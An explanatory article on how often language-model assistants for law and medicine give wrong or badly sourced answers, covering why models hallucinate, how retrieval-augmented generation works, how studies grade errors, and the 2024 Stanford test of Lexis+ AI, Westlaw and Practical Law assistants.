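# The reliability of language-model assistants built for law, medicine, programming and other professions

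## What is a domain-specific assistant, and what does retrieval add?

A domain-specific assistant is a language-model product for the tasks of one profession. A language model is a program trained on a vast amount of text to continue whatever text it receives with likely words. ChatGPT is the best-known product built on one. Professional assistants usually also connect the model to a corpus, a collection of documents that the profession already trusts. The corpus contains court opinions and statutes for lawyers, journal articles and treatment guidelines for doctors, and technical documentation for programmers.

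A lawyer preparing a motion might ask such an assistant whether any appeals court has excused a late filing on facts like her client's, and expect a short answer with cases she can cite. A doctor might ask whether the usual dose of a drug still applies to a patient with failing kidneys. A programmer might ask which function to use from a library, a package of code that other people wrote, and what order its arguments go in.

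All three could look the answer up. They use the assistant to skip the searching and most of the reading, which only works if the answer agrees with the sources. But a wrong answer can look just like a right one. It may contain a case name with a plausible volume and page number, a dose in the correct units, or a function name in the library's own style.

### Why a model without documents invents facts

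A model without access to documents can draw only on what it learned in training, which is stored in its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Its answers, which researchers call closed-book answers, are usually right about well-known facts. But the model often gives plausible but false answers about obscure ones, and these are commonly called hallucinations.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, 2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it answered July 3, June 15 and January 1, all of them wrong, because his birthday is in autumn.

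Their explanation is statistical. Training fits a model to the patterns in text, and spelling, for example, has plenty of pattern to learn. A birthday has none, because nothing in a person's name hints at the date. To make this precise, the authors imagine a sorting test in which half the statements are true and half are random falsehoods, and the model's own probabilities decide which pile each statement goes in. They prove that

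error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when sorting − (number of valid statements ÷ number of false ones) − δ,

where δ measures how far the model's probabilities are out of line with the training data. For birthdays that never occurred in training, sorting is a coin toss, with an error rate near one half. There are 364 wrong dates for each right one, so the first correction almost vanishes, and δ tends to be small after the first round of training. Twice one half is one: on such facts the model will nearly always be wrong, unless it declines to answer.

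An earlier paper, Kalai and Vempala (2023), *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, had already linked hallucination to rare facts. The error rate on arbitrary facts should be at least the share of them that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20 percent of birthdays appear once, for example, we should expect errors on at least 20 percent of birthdays. The number of facts seen once is a standard statistical guide to how many were never seen. Kalai and Vempala put references in the same class, since no rule lets anyone work out a citation they haven't seen. This is a problem for lawyers, whose work depends on citations.

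These bounds apply to a model that has had only its first round of training, and a model that always answered "I don't know" would not be subject to them. Later training could in principle encourage models to give that answer more often. Kalai and colleagues, three of whom work at OpenAI, argue that it mostly has not, because the usual tests give a point for a correct answer and nothing for a blank, which makes guessing the better strategy.

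Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Legal Fictions*, measured how often language models give wrong closed-book answers about American law. They drew 5,000 cases from each of the three levels of the federal courts and sent more than 800,000 queries to four models from 2023. The queries covered fourteen kinds of question, ranging from whether a case exists to what it held. They checked answers against a database when one contained the correct answer. Otherwise, they asked the model the same question twice and counted contradictions, which gives only a minimum error rate because it misses errors the model repeats.

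*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025), the Stanford-led study of commercial legal products, cites average rates of 58 to 82 percent, while the published version of Dahl's article gives 58 percent for ChatGPT 4 and 88 percent for Llama 2. Errors were much less common for well-known cases. ChatGPT 4 never named the wrong court for a Supreme Court case, where the form of the citation shows which court it was, but it did so for 83 percent of the district court cases. A random sample includes many cases that few lawyers will ever need, so these figures probably overstate the error rate on everyday legal questions. The models tested are also long out of date, but newer ones have shown the same weakness. In May 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Meta for the title of Kalai's dissertation, and none of the three, answering without a web search, gave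 the right title or year.

### Retrieval, step by step

In retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, software searches a corpus for relevant passages and gives them to the model with the question, so the model doesn't have to rely only on what it learned in training. The name comes from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020). Magesh and colleagues illustrate the idea by asking what year the Supreme Court decided *Brown v. Board of Education*, the school segregation case. The example is slightly better than it looks because the Court issued two opinions under that name, one in 1954 that held segregation unconstitutional and one in 1955 on how to end it.

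Before anyone asks a question, software cuts every document into passages short enough to search separately. Lewis and colleagues cut Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words. In a legal corpus, the opening of the 1954 opinion, with the case name and date, would be one passage, and the Court's reasoning would fill others. Those later passages may contain no date, which is a reason to store the court, year and citation with each passage.

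An embedding model, typically a smaller neural network, then converts each passage into a vector, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers. Passages on similar subjects get similar vectors. The system converts the question in the same way. *Beyond Words* (2024), a paper on language models in risk analysis, describes how the question's vector must be in the same space as the documents' vectors for the two to be compared. A search for "the school segregation ruling" can then find *Brown* without naming the case. Simpler systems match keywords instead.

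Next comes the ranking. In the system of Lewis and colleagues, the probability that passage *z* is relevant to question *x* is proportional to exp(**d**(*z*) · **q**(*x*)), where **d** and **q** are the two vectors and the dot stands for multiplying them number by number and adding up the products. Suppose, with invented vectors of three numbers, that the question about *Brown* becomes (0.9, 0.1, 0.4):

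| Passage | Vector | Score | Share of probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening of the 1954 opinion | (0.8, 0.2, 0.5) | 0.94 | 43% |
| Opening of the 1955 opinion | (0.7, 0.1, 0.3) | 0.76 | 36% |
| A school board's contract dispute | (0.1, 0.9, 0.2) | 0.26 | 22% |

The system keeps the top few passages. Lewis and colleagues trained their system with five or ten. Many products also filter the passages, for instance by dropping those that score below a cutoff or come from the wrong court. Here a filter would remove the contract dispute and leave both *Brown* opinions.

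The software then assembles the prompt, which is the full text the model receives. It contains the surviving passages, the user's question, and usually an instruction to answer from the passages. Because the prompt includes both openings, the model can state in its answer that the Court decided the case in 1954 and issued a second opinion on remedies in 1955.

The last step is adding citations. Commonly, the passages in the prompt are numbered, the model puts the matching number after each claim, and the software turns the numbers into links. The lawyer can click through to the opinion and read the date herself. But if the search had returned only the 1955 opinion, the assistant would probably have answered "1955", with a working link to a real Supreme Court opinion called *Brown v. Board of Education*.

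On Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions, the best retrieval system from Lewis and colleagues matched the reference answer 44.5 percent of the time, compared with 34.5 percent for T5-11B, which answers without retrieval. In a separate comparison of 452 pairs of generated quiz questions, human judges found the retrieval system more factual in 42.7 percent of pairs and the same kind of model without retrieval more factual in 7.1 percent. These results come from small models from 2020, so they support the claim that retrieval helps, but not an estimate of how much it helps current models.

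In the same paper, the system still got 11.8 percent of the Natural Questions right when none of the retrieved passages contained the answer, because it could use what the model had learned in training. This helps in a quiz, but it also means that a sentence in a legal memo may come from the model's memory even though the product advertises answers from a trusted corpus.

Retrieval also makes an assistant easier to update. Lewis and colleagues showed that they could update their system's answers by swapping the document index, with no new training. Johnston writes in *Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG)*, an article for lawyers, that training a model is too expensive to repeat often, whereas a legal publisher can add new opinions to a database as they come out.

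### Further training and repeated search

Companies can also adapt a model to a profession by training it further on professional texts, which engineers call fine-tuning. This changes the model's parameters and can teach it a field's vocabulary and the layout of a good memo, but the model gives facts it learned this way as closed-book answers, with no passage for the user to check. Kalai and colleagues cite work from 2024 in which fine-tuning on new information lowered the hallucination rate at first and raised it later.

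The two methods are easy to combine. Dahl and colleagues described fine-tuning on a law firm's own documents as the business model of Harvey, a legal start-up, and Johnston mentioned a Harvey product that searches firms' databases through RAG.

In the pipeline above, the software searches once and the model works with the results. In newer designs, which vendors call agentic systems, the model itself plans the research, issues a query, reads the results and decides what to look for next. Dahn (2025), in *Thomson Reuters Is Changing Legal Research Forever*, contrasts the Westlaw assistant of 2023 with the company's Deep Research, which can also use tools such as KeyCite, Westlaw's service for checking whether a case is still good law. This would be more than the *Brown* question needs. It should help more with a question such as how one circuit's courts have treated a doctrine over twenty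 years, where the model can use the first results to choose the second search.

The leading legal products of 2026 are of this repeated-search type, with retrieval still at the core and some specialized models mixed in:

- Thomson Reuters rebuilt its assistant, CoCounsel Legal, on Anthropic's toolkit for agents. Ramanathan (2026), in *CoCounsel Legal*, describes a system that plans, picks tools, retrieves from Westlaw and keeps a ledger of every source and passage it reads. Thomson Reuters (2026) announced general availability on August 20, and *CoCounsel Legal — August 2026 Releases* (2026) credits "sharper analysis" to the company's own legal AI model.
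- LexisNexis (2025) describes a similar arrangement for its Protégé assistant, in which one agent splits a request into legal questions and others search the web or the customer's files. The company also lists "legal-tuned models" among its technology. Its older product, Lexis+ AI, has carried the name *Lexis+ with Protégé* since early 2026.

These descriptions come from the vendors and are evidence of how the products work, not of how accurate they are. LexisNexis has also added a layer that flags citations it cannot verify against LexisNexis's own sources, according to LawNext's *LexisNexis Expands Lexis+ with Protégé* (2026). This check should catch citations to cases that do not exist, but it is harder to determine whether a real case supports the sentence that cites it.

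### What the vendors promised

The companies selling the first generation of these products made much bolder claims. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) collected several in the preprint of their Stanford-led study. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations." Casetext, the original maker of CoCounsel, wrote that its product "does not make up facts." Thomson Reuters wrote that "we avoid" hallucinations by relying on Westlaw's content, and in February 2024 one of its executives said that RAG "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero" in Westlaw's assistant.

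Some of this wording is narrower than it sounds. LexisNexis applied "hallucination-free" to *linked citations*, and an answer can link to a real case and still misdescribe it. Magesh and colleagues complain that marketing materials often did not define "hallucination" and that none of the companies had published evidence for their claims. Outsiders could not easily check the claims because the systems were closed and their terms of use were restrictive.

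By January 2024, at least 41 of the 100 largest American law firms had begun to use AI in some form. Courts had sanctioned lawyers for filing briefs that cited cases ChatGPT had made up, and by May more than 25 federal judges had ordered lawyers to disclose or limit their use of AI. Lawyers need to know how often these tools are wrong. If the error rate really is close to zero, occasional spot checks are enough, but if one answer in five is wrong, they have to check everything and lose much of the time they saved. In 2024 Magesh and colleagues therefore tested the products on more than 200 preregistered legal questions and concluded that the providers had overstated their claims.

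## How do researchers define, count and grade errors?

Whether a vendor has overstated its accuracy depends on what counts as an error. Magesh and colleagues found that Thomson Reuters executives used the word "hallucination" in two ways. One seemed to mean only invented cases, statutes and regulations. Another, in a December 2023 press release, meant answers that sound plausible but are completely false. The LexisNexis promise covered only linked citations, so an assistant that answered every question with a link to *Brown v. Board of Education* would have satisfied it.

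### Correctness and groundedness

Magesh and colleagues at Stanford graded each answer for correctness, then graded the correct ones for groundedness. An answer is *correct* if it is accurate and relevant, *incorrect* if it contains any false statement, and a *refusal* if the assistant declines to answer or gives an irrelevant answer. A correct answer is *grounded* if its key claims cite sources that apply and support them, *misgrounded* if a cited source does not apply or does not support the claim, and *ungrounded* if the key claims have no citation.

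| Answer | Correctness | Groundedness | Overall label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, citing *Obergefell v. Hodges* (2015) | Correct | Grounded | Accurate |
| Yes, citing *Miranda v. Arizona* (1966) | Correct | Misgrounded | Hallucinated |
| Yes, with no citation | Correct | Ungrounded | Incomplete |
| No, there is no such right | Incorrect | Not graded | Hallucinated |
| "I cannot answer that question" | Refusal | Not graded | Incomplete |

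The *Miranda* answer is true, but it counts as a hallucination because it cites a case about police questioning to support a claim about marriage. A lawyer who pasted it into a brief would embarrass herself. The answer without a citation gets a milder label because it makes no false claim about a source, although the lawyer still has to find the authority herself.

Some of the grading rules are debatable. Magesh and colleagues label an answer misgrounded if it relies on an overruled case, though they concede that such a case might still be a useful starting point for a lawyer. They also count a partly correct answer as correct, even if it leaves part of the question unanswered.

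Computer scientists use "grounded" differently, usually to mean that an answer sticks to the passages the system retrieved, whether or not those were the right passages. Suppose the search returns only a 2006 state court opinion that upheld a ban on same-sex marriage, and the assistant reports that same-sex couples have no right to marry. Computer scientists would call that answer grounded, even though it gets the law wrong. A vendor could therefore report near-perfect groundedness for a product that often retrieves the wrong law.

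Medical researchers disagree about definitions too. *Retrieve-Then-Verify for Evaluating Evidence Support and Hallucination* defines hallucinations as output that the source materials do not support, while *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* defines them as incorrect statements that contradict established knowledge. Under the first definition, a true statement that appears nowhere in the sources is a hallucination and an outdated dose copied accurately from an old guideline is not, while under the second the reverse is true.

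Most medical citation studies separate invented references from real ones that fail to support the claim. In *Med-V1*, Jin, Fang and colleagues (2026) call the first citation fabrication and the second content hallucination. They count a citation as fabricated when their software can't match it to an article in PubMed, the main index of medical literature, so a real but badly garbled reference could be counted as fabricated. *Prompt matters*, a test of chatbots on a urological condition, adds the case where a link leads to a different source from the one named, but that source still contains the information. *When fluency outpaces provenance* also requires that the source be adequate for the patient and the decision at hand. For example, a small study of healthy young men may fully support a sentence about a drug but still be a poor reason to give that drug to an eighty-year-old.

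### Claims, answers and denominators

Researchers can count errors per claim or per answer, and the two rates can be far apart. If each claim in an answer has a 2 percent chance of being wrong, independently of the others, then the chance that an answer of 20 claims contains at least one error is

1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33.

If 98 percent of a product's claims are accurate, each answer contains 20 claims, and errors are independent, about one answer in three would contain an error. Real errors are rarely independent, because one bad search result can spoil several sentences at once. At the same accuracy, the share of flawed answers could range from 2 percent, if the errors all fell in the same few answers, to 40 percent, if no two fell in the same answer.

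Long answers look worse when researchers count the answers that contain an error rather than the claims that are wrong. In the *Med-V1* study, human experts made an average of 10.3 claims per answer to a set of medical questions. GPT-4o made between 5 and 7, depending on the citation format the researchers asked for, and GPT-5 made between 19 and 36. If 2 percent of each model's claims were wrong, 10 to 14 percent of GPT-4o's answers would contain an error, compared with 31 to 52 percent of GPT-5's.

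Magesh and colleagues point out that longer answers leave more room for error. Westlaw's assistant had the highest hallucination rate of the three legal products, 33 percent, and wrote the longest answers, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI. If errors were spread evenly over the words, lengthening Lexis+ AI's answers to match Westlaw's would raise its rate from 17 percent to about 26 percent. Length therefore probably explains part of the gap but not all of it.

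When researchers count errors per claim, an assistant can lower its error rate by padding answers with safe, obvious sentences. The rate per answer is usually more useful to a lawyer or doctor who intends to rely on the whole answer, while the rate per claim is a better guide to how much checking each sentence needs.

The hallucination rate also depends on which answers are counted. Ask Practical Law AI, the third legal product in the Stanford study, hallucinated on a little over one question in six, about as often as Lexis+ AI. But it gave incomplete answers to 62 percent of the questions, and if we exclude those, the rate is close to half. Both figures are correct. The lower one measures how often a lawyer's question leads to a hallucination, while the higher one measures how often a full, cited answer contains one, and so how far she should trust such an answer.

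### Omissions and harm

An answer can be dangerous even if it contains no false statements. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an answer that correctly describes a drug's benefits but leaves out a dangerous interaction with another drug. The patient can't tell from the answer that a warning is missing, whereas she might notice a false statement if it contradicts something she reads elsewhere.

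Under the Stanford scheme such an answer would count as correct, but other graders penalize omissions. In *VLAIR* (2025), a comparison of legal research products by Vals, a company that tests AI systems, graders awarded up to three points for accuracy and took points off for both omissions and errors. *A Dataset of Medical Questions Paired with Automatically Generated Answers* labels each assertion as required, unnecessary, borderline or inappropriate, and reserves "inappropriate" for advice that could harm a patient who followed it. A grader can check an answer against the required assertions to see which ones it lacks.

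A plain error rate also leaves out severity, so a wrong publication year and a tenfold overdose each count as one error. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) describes a medical test that measures how much harm a recommendation could do by including bad advice or leaving out good advice. The test also scores doing nothing, so readers can compare that with an assistant's advice. According to *No-Harm-Jury* (2026), the test covered 20 language models and four retrieval-based clinical tools, and the advice carried potential for severe harm in up to 24.6 percent of cases. Omissions made up more than 80 percent of the severe errors, so a test that looked only for false statements would have missed most of them.

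*IatroBench* (2026) scores harm from what a model says separately from harm from what it leaves out. GPT-5.2 averaged 0.09 on the first measure and 1.13 on the second. A model can score low on the first just by being cautious, so judging assistants only by their rate of false statements may favor those that say too little.

### Sampling error

Every test uses a sample of questions, and a different sample would give a somewhat different result. Suppose an assistant gets 34 of 200 questions wrong, an error rate *p* of 17 percent. The usual approximation for a 95 percent confidence interval, with *n* questions, is

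*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = 0.17 ± 0.05,

or roughly 12 to 22 percent. If researchers repeated the test many times with fresh questions of the same kind, about 95 percent of the intervals they calculated this way would contain the true rate.

An interval this wide can refute a claim of near-zero errors, but it can't show whether a product with a measured rate of 17 percent is better than one with 20 percent. Results for subgroups are even less certain. The Stanford set had only 22 false-premise questions, which assume something untrue. If an assistant failed 4 of them, its error rate would be 18 percent, with an interval of about 2 to 34 percent.

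A product that makes no errors on 200 questions could still have a true error rate as high as 1.5 percent. For a large firm asking thousands of questions a month, that would mean dozens of flawed answers. To measure an error rate of 17 percent to within one percentage point, researchers would need about 5,400 questions. Few teams can afford that many when a lawyer or doctor has to grade every answer.

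### Human graders

Programmers can often test code by running it. For legal and medical answers, someone usually has to read the answer, open the sources and judge whether the answer is right, and two experts won't always agree.

Researchers use several methods to make grading fairer and more consistent. In *Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards*, two physicians from the relevant specialty graded each answer without knowing which of seven models had written it or how the other physician had graded it. The researchers removed formatting that might identify a model and shuffled the answers. When the two physicians disagreed, they searched the literature and reached a decision with a third, senior physician. Vals also hid the products' names from its graders, but it averaged their scores and used a third grader only to verify zeros. Averaging takes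 less work, but it can produce a score that neither grader gave, such as a two when one grader gives three points and the other gives one.

In the Stanford study, one of three graders labeled each answer. A fourth grader, who had seen only the written instructions, then labeled a random sample of 48 answers without access to the earlier labels. The fourth grader's labels matched the earlier ones on 41 of the 48 answers (85.4 percent).

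Some of those matches would have occurred by luck. Cohen's kappa is a standard measure that corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if each grader assigned labels at random but used each label as often as they actually did. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Magesh and colleagues report a kappa of 0.77, which means the graders' agreement was 77 percent of the way from chance to perfect. Solving the equation for *p*ₑ gives about 0.37, slightly more than the one third expected from three equally common labels.

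Correcting for chance agreement matters most when one label dominates. If two graders each call 90 percent of answers correct, they will agree 82 percent of the time by chance. An observed agreement of 90 percent then gives a kappa of only 0.44.

The Stanford figure is respectable for difficult legal work, but it rests on only 48 answers. With a sample that small, the formula from the last section gives a range of about 75 to 95 percent for the raw agreement. Kappa also measures consistency rather than truth, so it can be high when two lawyers share the same mistaken view of a doctrine.

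Agreement also depends on how fine the grading scale is. Jin and colleagues asked three people with biomedical training to rate, on a five-point scale, how well articles supported 100 claims, and then to discuss their disagreements and reach a consensus. Their individual ratings had matched the consensus on only 54, 57 and 69 claims. When the researchers merged the scale into "contradicts", "neutral" and "supports", each person matched it on between 73 and 78. Because the three raters formed the consensus themselves, an outsider might have matched it less often.

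### Model graders

Because expert time is expensive, many researchers now use a model grader, a language model that scores another system's answers. They give it the question, the answer and a set of criteria, sometimes with a reference answer or the cited source, and it returns a score, often with an explanation. To validate the grader, researchers compare its scores with experts' scores on a sample of the same answers.

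A model grader can agree closely with physicians. In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, physicians and a model grader each sorted 1,285 exchanges between an assistant and 112 surgical patients at two Mayo Clinic sites. They agreed on 93.1 percent, with a kappa of 0.852. When responses were classed simply as right or wrong, the grader apparently marked right about one in ten of those the physicians had marked wrong. The task was also fairly narrow, with one assistant answering questions about upcoming or recent procedures.

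Model graders agree less with human graders as the task gets harder. Li, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework*, reviewed 49 studies and found agreement scores of 0.82 to 0.93 for structured documentation but 0.47 to 0.71 for complex reasoning. Physicians don't agree much on the hard tasks either. On HealthBench, a large set of medical conversations with grading criteria written by physicians, agreement ranged from 0.57 to 0.71 between model and physician, and from 0.57 to 0.73 between physicians. The model agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other, but when physicians disagree this often, that is only weak evidence that the model's grades are right.

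DeLucia and colleagues gave model graders a harder test: spotting answers with important omissions. For one set of 540 answers, clinicians had recorded what was missing and how much harm each omission could cause. The researchers tried three models with several sets of instructions and measured AUC, the chance that a grader will rank a randomly chosen complete answer above a randomly chosen incomplete one. The graders scored between 0.49 and 0.56, while random guessing would score 0.5. Clinicians using the graders to catch 90 percent of the incomplete answers would still have had to read about 90 percent of all the answers.

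The graders did somewhat better on answers from HealthBench, with AUCs of up to 0.66. But DeLucia and colleagues had no clinician scores for those answers, so they had GPT-4.1 apply the physicians' criteria and treated its grades as the clinicians' verdict. When they gave other models the same criteria, the AUC rose to between 0.85 and 0.93. They set that result aside as circular, since it showed mainly that models grade similarly when they use the same criteria.

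Adding worked examples to one set of instructions led Llama 3.3 to flag more HealthBench answers as incomplete, but didn't make it better at telling them from complete ones. The share of incomplete answers it caught rose from 27 to 68 percent, while its AUC barely changed, from 0.65 to 0.64. When a model grader and a clinician both called an answer incomplete, an agreement rate based only on verdicts would count a match, but their reasons fully matched only 24.6 percent of the time. In one case, the clinician's reason was a missing warning about weights that could drop on the patient's abdomen, while the model's was a missing warning about preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy.

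Graders may also share the weaknesses of the systems they grade. Li and colleagues warn that a model will tend to pass errors made by models in its own family, because it lacks the same knowledge. Of the 49 studies, 27 used only OpenAI's GPT models as graders, 36 reported no test for bias and 13 involved no human experts. The main scores in *IatroBench* come from Opus, an Anthropic model that also had the lowest, and therefore best, score for harmful omissions among the six models tested. Opus may have deserved that result, but readers can't rule out bias from those scores alone.

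*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a second review, describes cruder failures, in which graders confuse surface features with quality, invent flaws in the answer, or change the task they were supposed to grade. In law, *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) reports on three models that took the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber. Another model's grades differed substantially from the examining committee's. The committee worried that the polished style of the drafts could mislead inexperienced lawyers, and it may well mislead a model grader too.

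Magesh and colleagues decided against using a language model as the grader for two reasons. First, they wrote that language models in 2024 could not reliably tell a court's holding from its passing remarks, though more capable models may do better. The second problem is harder to solve. An answer may describe the cited case accurately and still be wrong because a later case overruled it, and a grader that sees only the answer and the cited case would need to do its own legal research to detect the error.

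The human labels can also be flawed. Jin and colleagues reviewed 100 disagreements with the official label for each of two versions of their grader. In 68 cases for one version and 71 for the other, the grader's verdict was also acceptable or the claim was badly written. But when they used the grader to look for false citations in clinical guidelines, human reviewers checked 100 of the contradictions it flagged and confirmed only 32. The grader had read only titles and abstracts, which explains some of the false alarms. For now, model graders seem most useful for narrow tasks on which experts have checked them, or for listing suspicious cases for a person to read.

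### Which questions, and which products?

Even carefully graded tests can mislead if they ask the wrong questions. Magesh and colleagues at Stanford deliberately chose hard ones, including points on which courts disagree and areas where the law had recently changed. Lawyers use research services for such questions, and a few failures are enough to refute a promise of no hallucinations. But the researchers say their error rates do not estimate how often the products fail in everyday use. Estimating that would require knowing what customers ask, and only the vendors have that information.

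A test can also be too easy. Vals told the products where to look, with instructions such as "Search California primary law to answer this question." Vals acknowledges that this may not have fully tested their ability to find sources. Lawyers often have to work out for themselves which body of law applies.

It can be unclear which version of a product a test measured, because commercial assistants change without notice. Magesh and colleagues saw Lexis+ AI's answers shift while they were testing it in March and April 2024. LexisNexis later released a second generation of the product, and the journal version of the study came out in 2025. Even an unchanged product may answer the same question differently on different days. Vals submitted each question at least three times to reduce this variation, while Magesh and colleagues typed their questions in by hand.

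The study had only 202 questions, partly because the LexisNexis terms of service prohibited automated queries. Thomson Reuters turned down three requests for access to Westlaw's assistant and granted it only after the team had published its first results. The team tested that assistant in late May, about a month after the other products, and added it to the June 2024 version of the preprint.

Typing questions into a vendor's website gives the vendor a copy of them. The vendor could then fix those particular answers without fixing the underlying weakness, or the questions could end up in a future model's training data. Magesh and colleagues therefore kept a random half of their questions and answers private. This protects later tests against anyone who learns from the published half, but not against the vendors, who have already received every question. Vals gave no vendor its question set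 in advance, but it too had to submit the questions to the products.

Vals gets access to products by testing only those whose makers agree. It lets each vendor withdraw before publication, and the vendors that had signed up for legal research in its first report chose not to take part when Vals moved the subject to a separate study. They may have had innocent reasons, but if companies that expect low scores tend to stay away, the published average will overstate how well the market as a whole performs. Vals also discloses that at least one participant is its customer. Blind grading by outside lawyers and librarians limits how much Vals could favor a vendor in the scores, but it can't correct for missing products. Magesh and colleagues note that vendor-led audits in other industries have missed serious problems, for instance in facial recognition and hiring software.

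### What preregistration fixes

Researchers who preregister a study post their questions, and often their planned analysis, in a public registry before they collect results. Otherwise, a team could try 500 questions, keep the 200 that made a product look worst, and report an inflated error rate. A vendor could likewise keep only the questions that made its product look best.

The Stanford team registered its questions on March 22, 2024, and reports that it had already tried one of them, about abortion law. During the test, it reworded a few questions to draw out more factual answers, which the registration allowed, and it reports that leaving those out makes little difference. Readers can judge these departures by comparing the study with the original plan.

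The headline analysis in *IatroBench* supports the prediction that all six models would cause some harm by omission. Under the analysis the researchers had registered in advance, the result was statistically significant for only five of the six. The exception was GPT-5.2, with a p-value of 0.08, meaning a result at least this strong would occur about 8 percent of the time if there were no real effect. The difference is small, but without the registration readers could not have known which analysis came first.

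Preregistration does not ensure that the questions are typical of a lawyer's work or that the graders are right about the law. A team can still register questions that it expects a product to fail, and the product can still change the day after the test.

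## How often do legal research assistants get the law wrong?

In spring 2024, Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI each gave a false or wrongly sourced answer to about one in six test questions, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research did so for one in three. Magesh and colleagues got these figures from 202 questions they had registered in advance. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which make these products, have since replaced or rebuilt their main assistants, so the results apply to the earlier versions, which were sold to lawyers with a promise of few or no hallucinations.

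### The questions and the products

| Group | Number | Example (shortened) |
|---|---|---|
| General research | 80 | What are the four fair use factors? |
| Specific to a place or time | 70 | In the Sixth Circuit, must an employer accommodate a disability that makes commuting difficult? |
| False premise | 22 | Find a case holding that a pedestrian can steal sunlight from solar panels. |
| Factual recall | 30 | Who wrote the majority opinion in *Candela Laser Corp. v. Cynosure*? |

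The general questions include 20 from bar exam practice papers and 20 from LegalBench, a public collection of legal tasks for testing language models. Another 20 are about how one Supreme Court decision treated an earlier one, such as whether the later one followed or overruled it. The rest are about the meaning of a legal doctrine, and half of those begin with an irrelevant paragraph.

In the second group, the right answer depends on where the client is or when she asks. Federal appeals courts are divided into regions called circuits, and two circuits can read the same statute differently until the Supreme Court resolves the difference. Of the questions in this group, 19 concern such splits, 11 concern law that had recently changed, and 10 concern the local rules of particular trial courts. The other 30 come from issues the Supreme Court decided between 2000 and 2019.

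LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, have long dominated the American market for legal research. LexisNexis launched Lexis+ AI in October 2023 and connected it to its full collection of cases, statutes and treatises. Westlaw's assistant followed in November. It had access to Westlaw's cases, statutes and regulations and appears to have run on OpenAI's GPT-4. Ask Practical Law AI, which came out in January 2024, searches a much smaller collection of about 90,000 guides and other documents that Thomson Reuters' own lawyers write for practitioners.

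For comparison, Magesh and colleagues put the same questions to GPT-4 without giving it any documents. They told it to answer precisely, to cite case law, and not to hedge unless it absolutely had to. These instructions made its answers easier to compare with those of the legal products, but probably also raised its error rate, since a model told not to hedge will guess at some questions it might otherwise decline to answer.

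### The results

| | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of full answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 131 (65%) | 37 (18%) | 34 (17%) | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 85 (42%) | 51 (25%) | 66 (33%) | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 40 (20%) | 128 (63%) | 34 (17%) | 46% |
| GPT-4, closed-book | 98 (49%) | 17 (8%) | 87 (43%) | 47% |

The last column leaves out incomplete answers. Lexis+ AI gave 165 full answers (202 − 37), and 34 of them, or 21 percent, were hallucinations. Magesh and colleagues chart the same kind of rate and conclude that Lexis+ AI did significantly better than the two Thomson Reuters products, and that the full answers from those two were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's.

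Ask Practical Law AI gave only 74 full answers, so its error rate of 46 percent is uncertain by about 11 points either way. That is too imprecise to distinguish it from Westlaw's 44 percent or GPT-4's 47 percent. The error rate for Lexis+ AI is uncertain by about 6 points, but it is still well below the others.

Because Westlaw's assistant appears to have run on GPT-4, comparing those two rows suggests what retrieval changed. The Westlaw product produced 21 fewer hallucinations than GPT-4 alone, but also 34 more incomplete answers and 13 fewer accurate ones, though the last difference is small enough to be chance. So most of the improvement came from answering less often. The comparison is rough because nobody outside the company knows which version of GPT-4 it used or what instructions it gave the model. Lexis+ AI produced far fewer hallucinations than GPT-4 and a third more answers that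 were accurate, so retrieval can also improve accuracy.

Results differ greatly between tasks, which the totals don't show. Each cell below gives the number of hallucinated answers, then the number of incomplete ones.

| Task | Questions | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Practical Law | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State a well-known rule | 20 | 0 / 0 | 9 / 0 | 2 / 1 | 1 / 3 |
| Bar exam problem | 20 | 6 / 6 | 7 / 2 | 9 / 5 | 9 / 2 |
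| How one Supreme Court case treated another | 20 | 8 / 4 | 5 / 13 | 0 / 20 | 16 / 0 |
| Issue from a Supreme Court case | 30 | 7 / 5 | 14 / 1 | 5 / 18 | 7 / 2 |
| Circuit split | 19 | 3 / 3 | 6 / 2 | 7 / 11 | 12 / 1 |
| Recent change in the law | 11 | 3 / 0 | 6 / 1 | 3 / 6 | 9 / 0 |
| Local court rule | 10 | 0 / 2 | 3 / 6 | 3 / 7 | 6 / 0 |
| Author of an opinion | 10 | 0 / 7 | 0 / 9 | 1 / 9 | 9 / 0 |

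Retrieval helped most on questions where a model's memory is weakest. GPT-4 named the wrong author for nine of ten obscure opinions, whereas Lexis+ AI and Westlaw's assistant named no wrong authors, mostly because they gave no full answer. On local court rules, Lexis+ AI was accurate eight times out of ten and GPT-4 was accurate four times out of ten. Each task had too few questions for fine comparisons, but these gaps are wide.

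GPT-4 hallucinated on only one of the 20 questions about famous rules, while Westlaw's assistant hallucinated on nine. One reason may be that graders marked an answer incorrect if it contained any false statement, even one that didn't matter to the question. For example, an assistant that stated the four fair use factors correctly but later misdescribed a case would fail the question.

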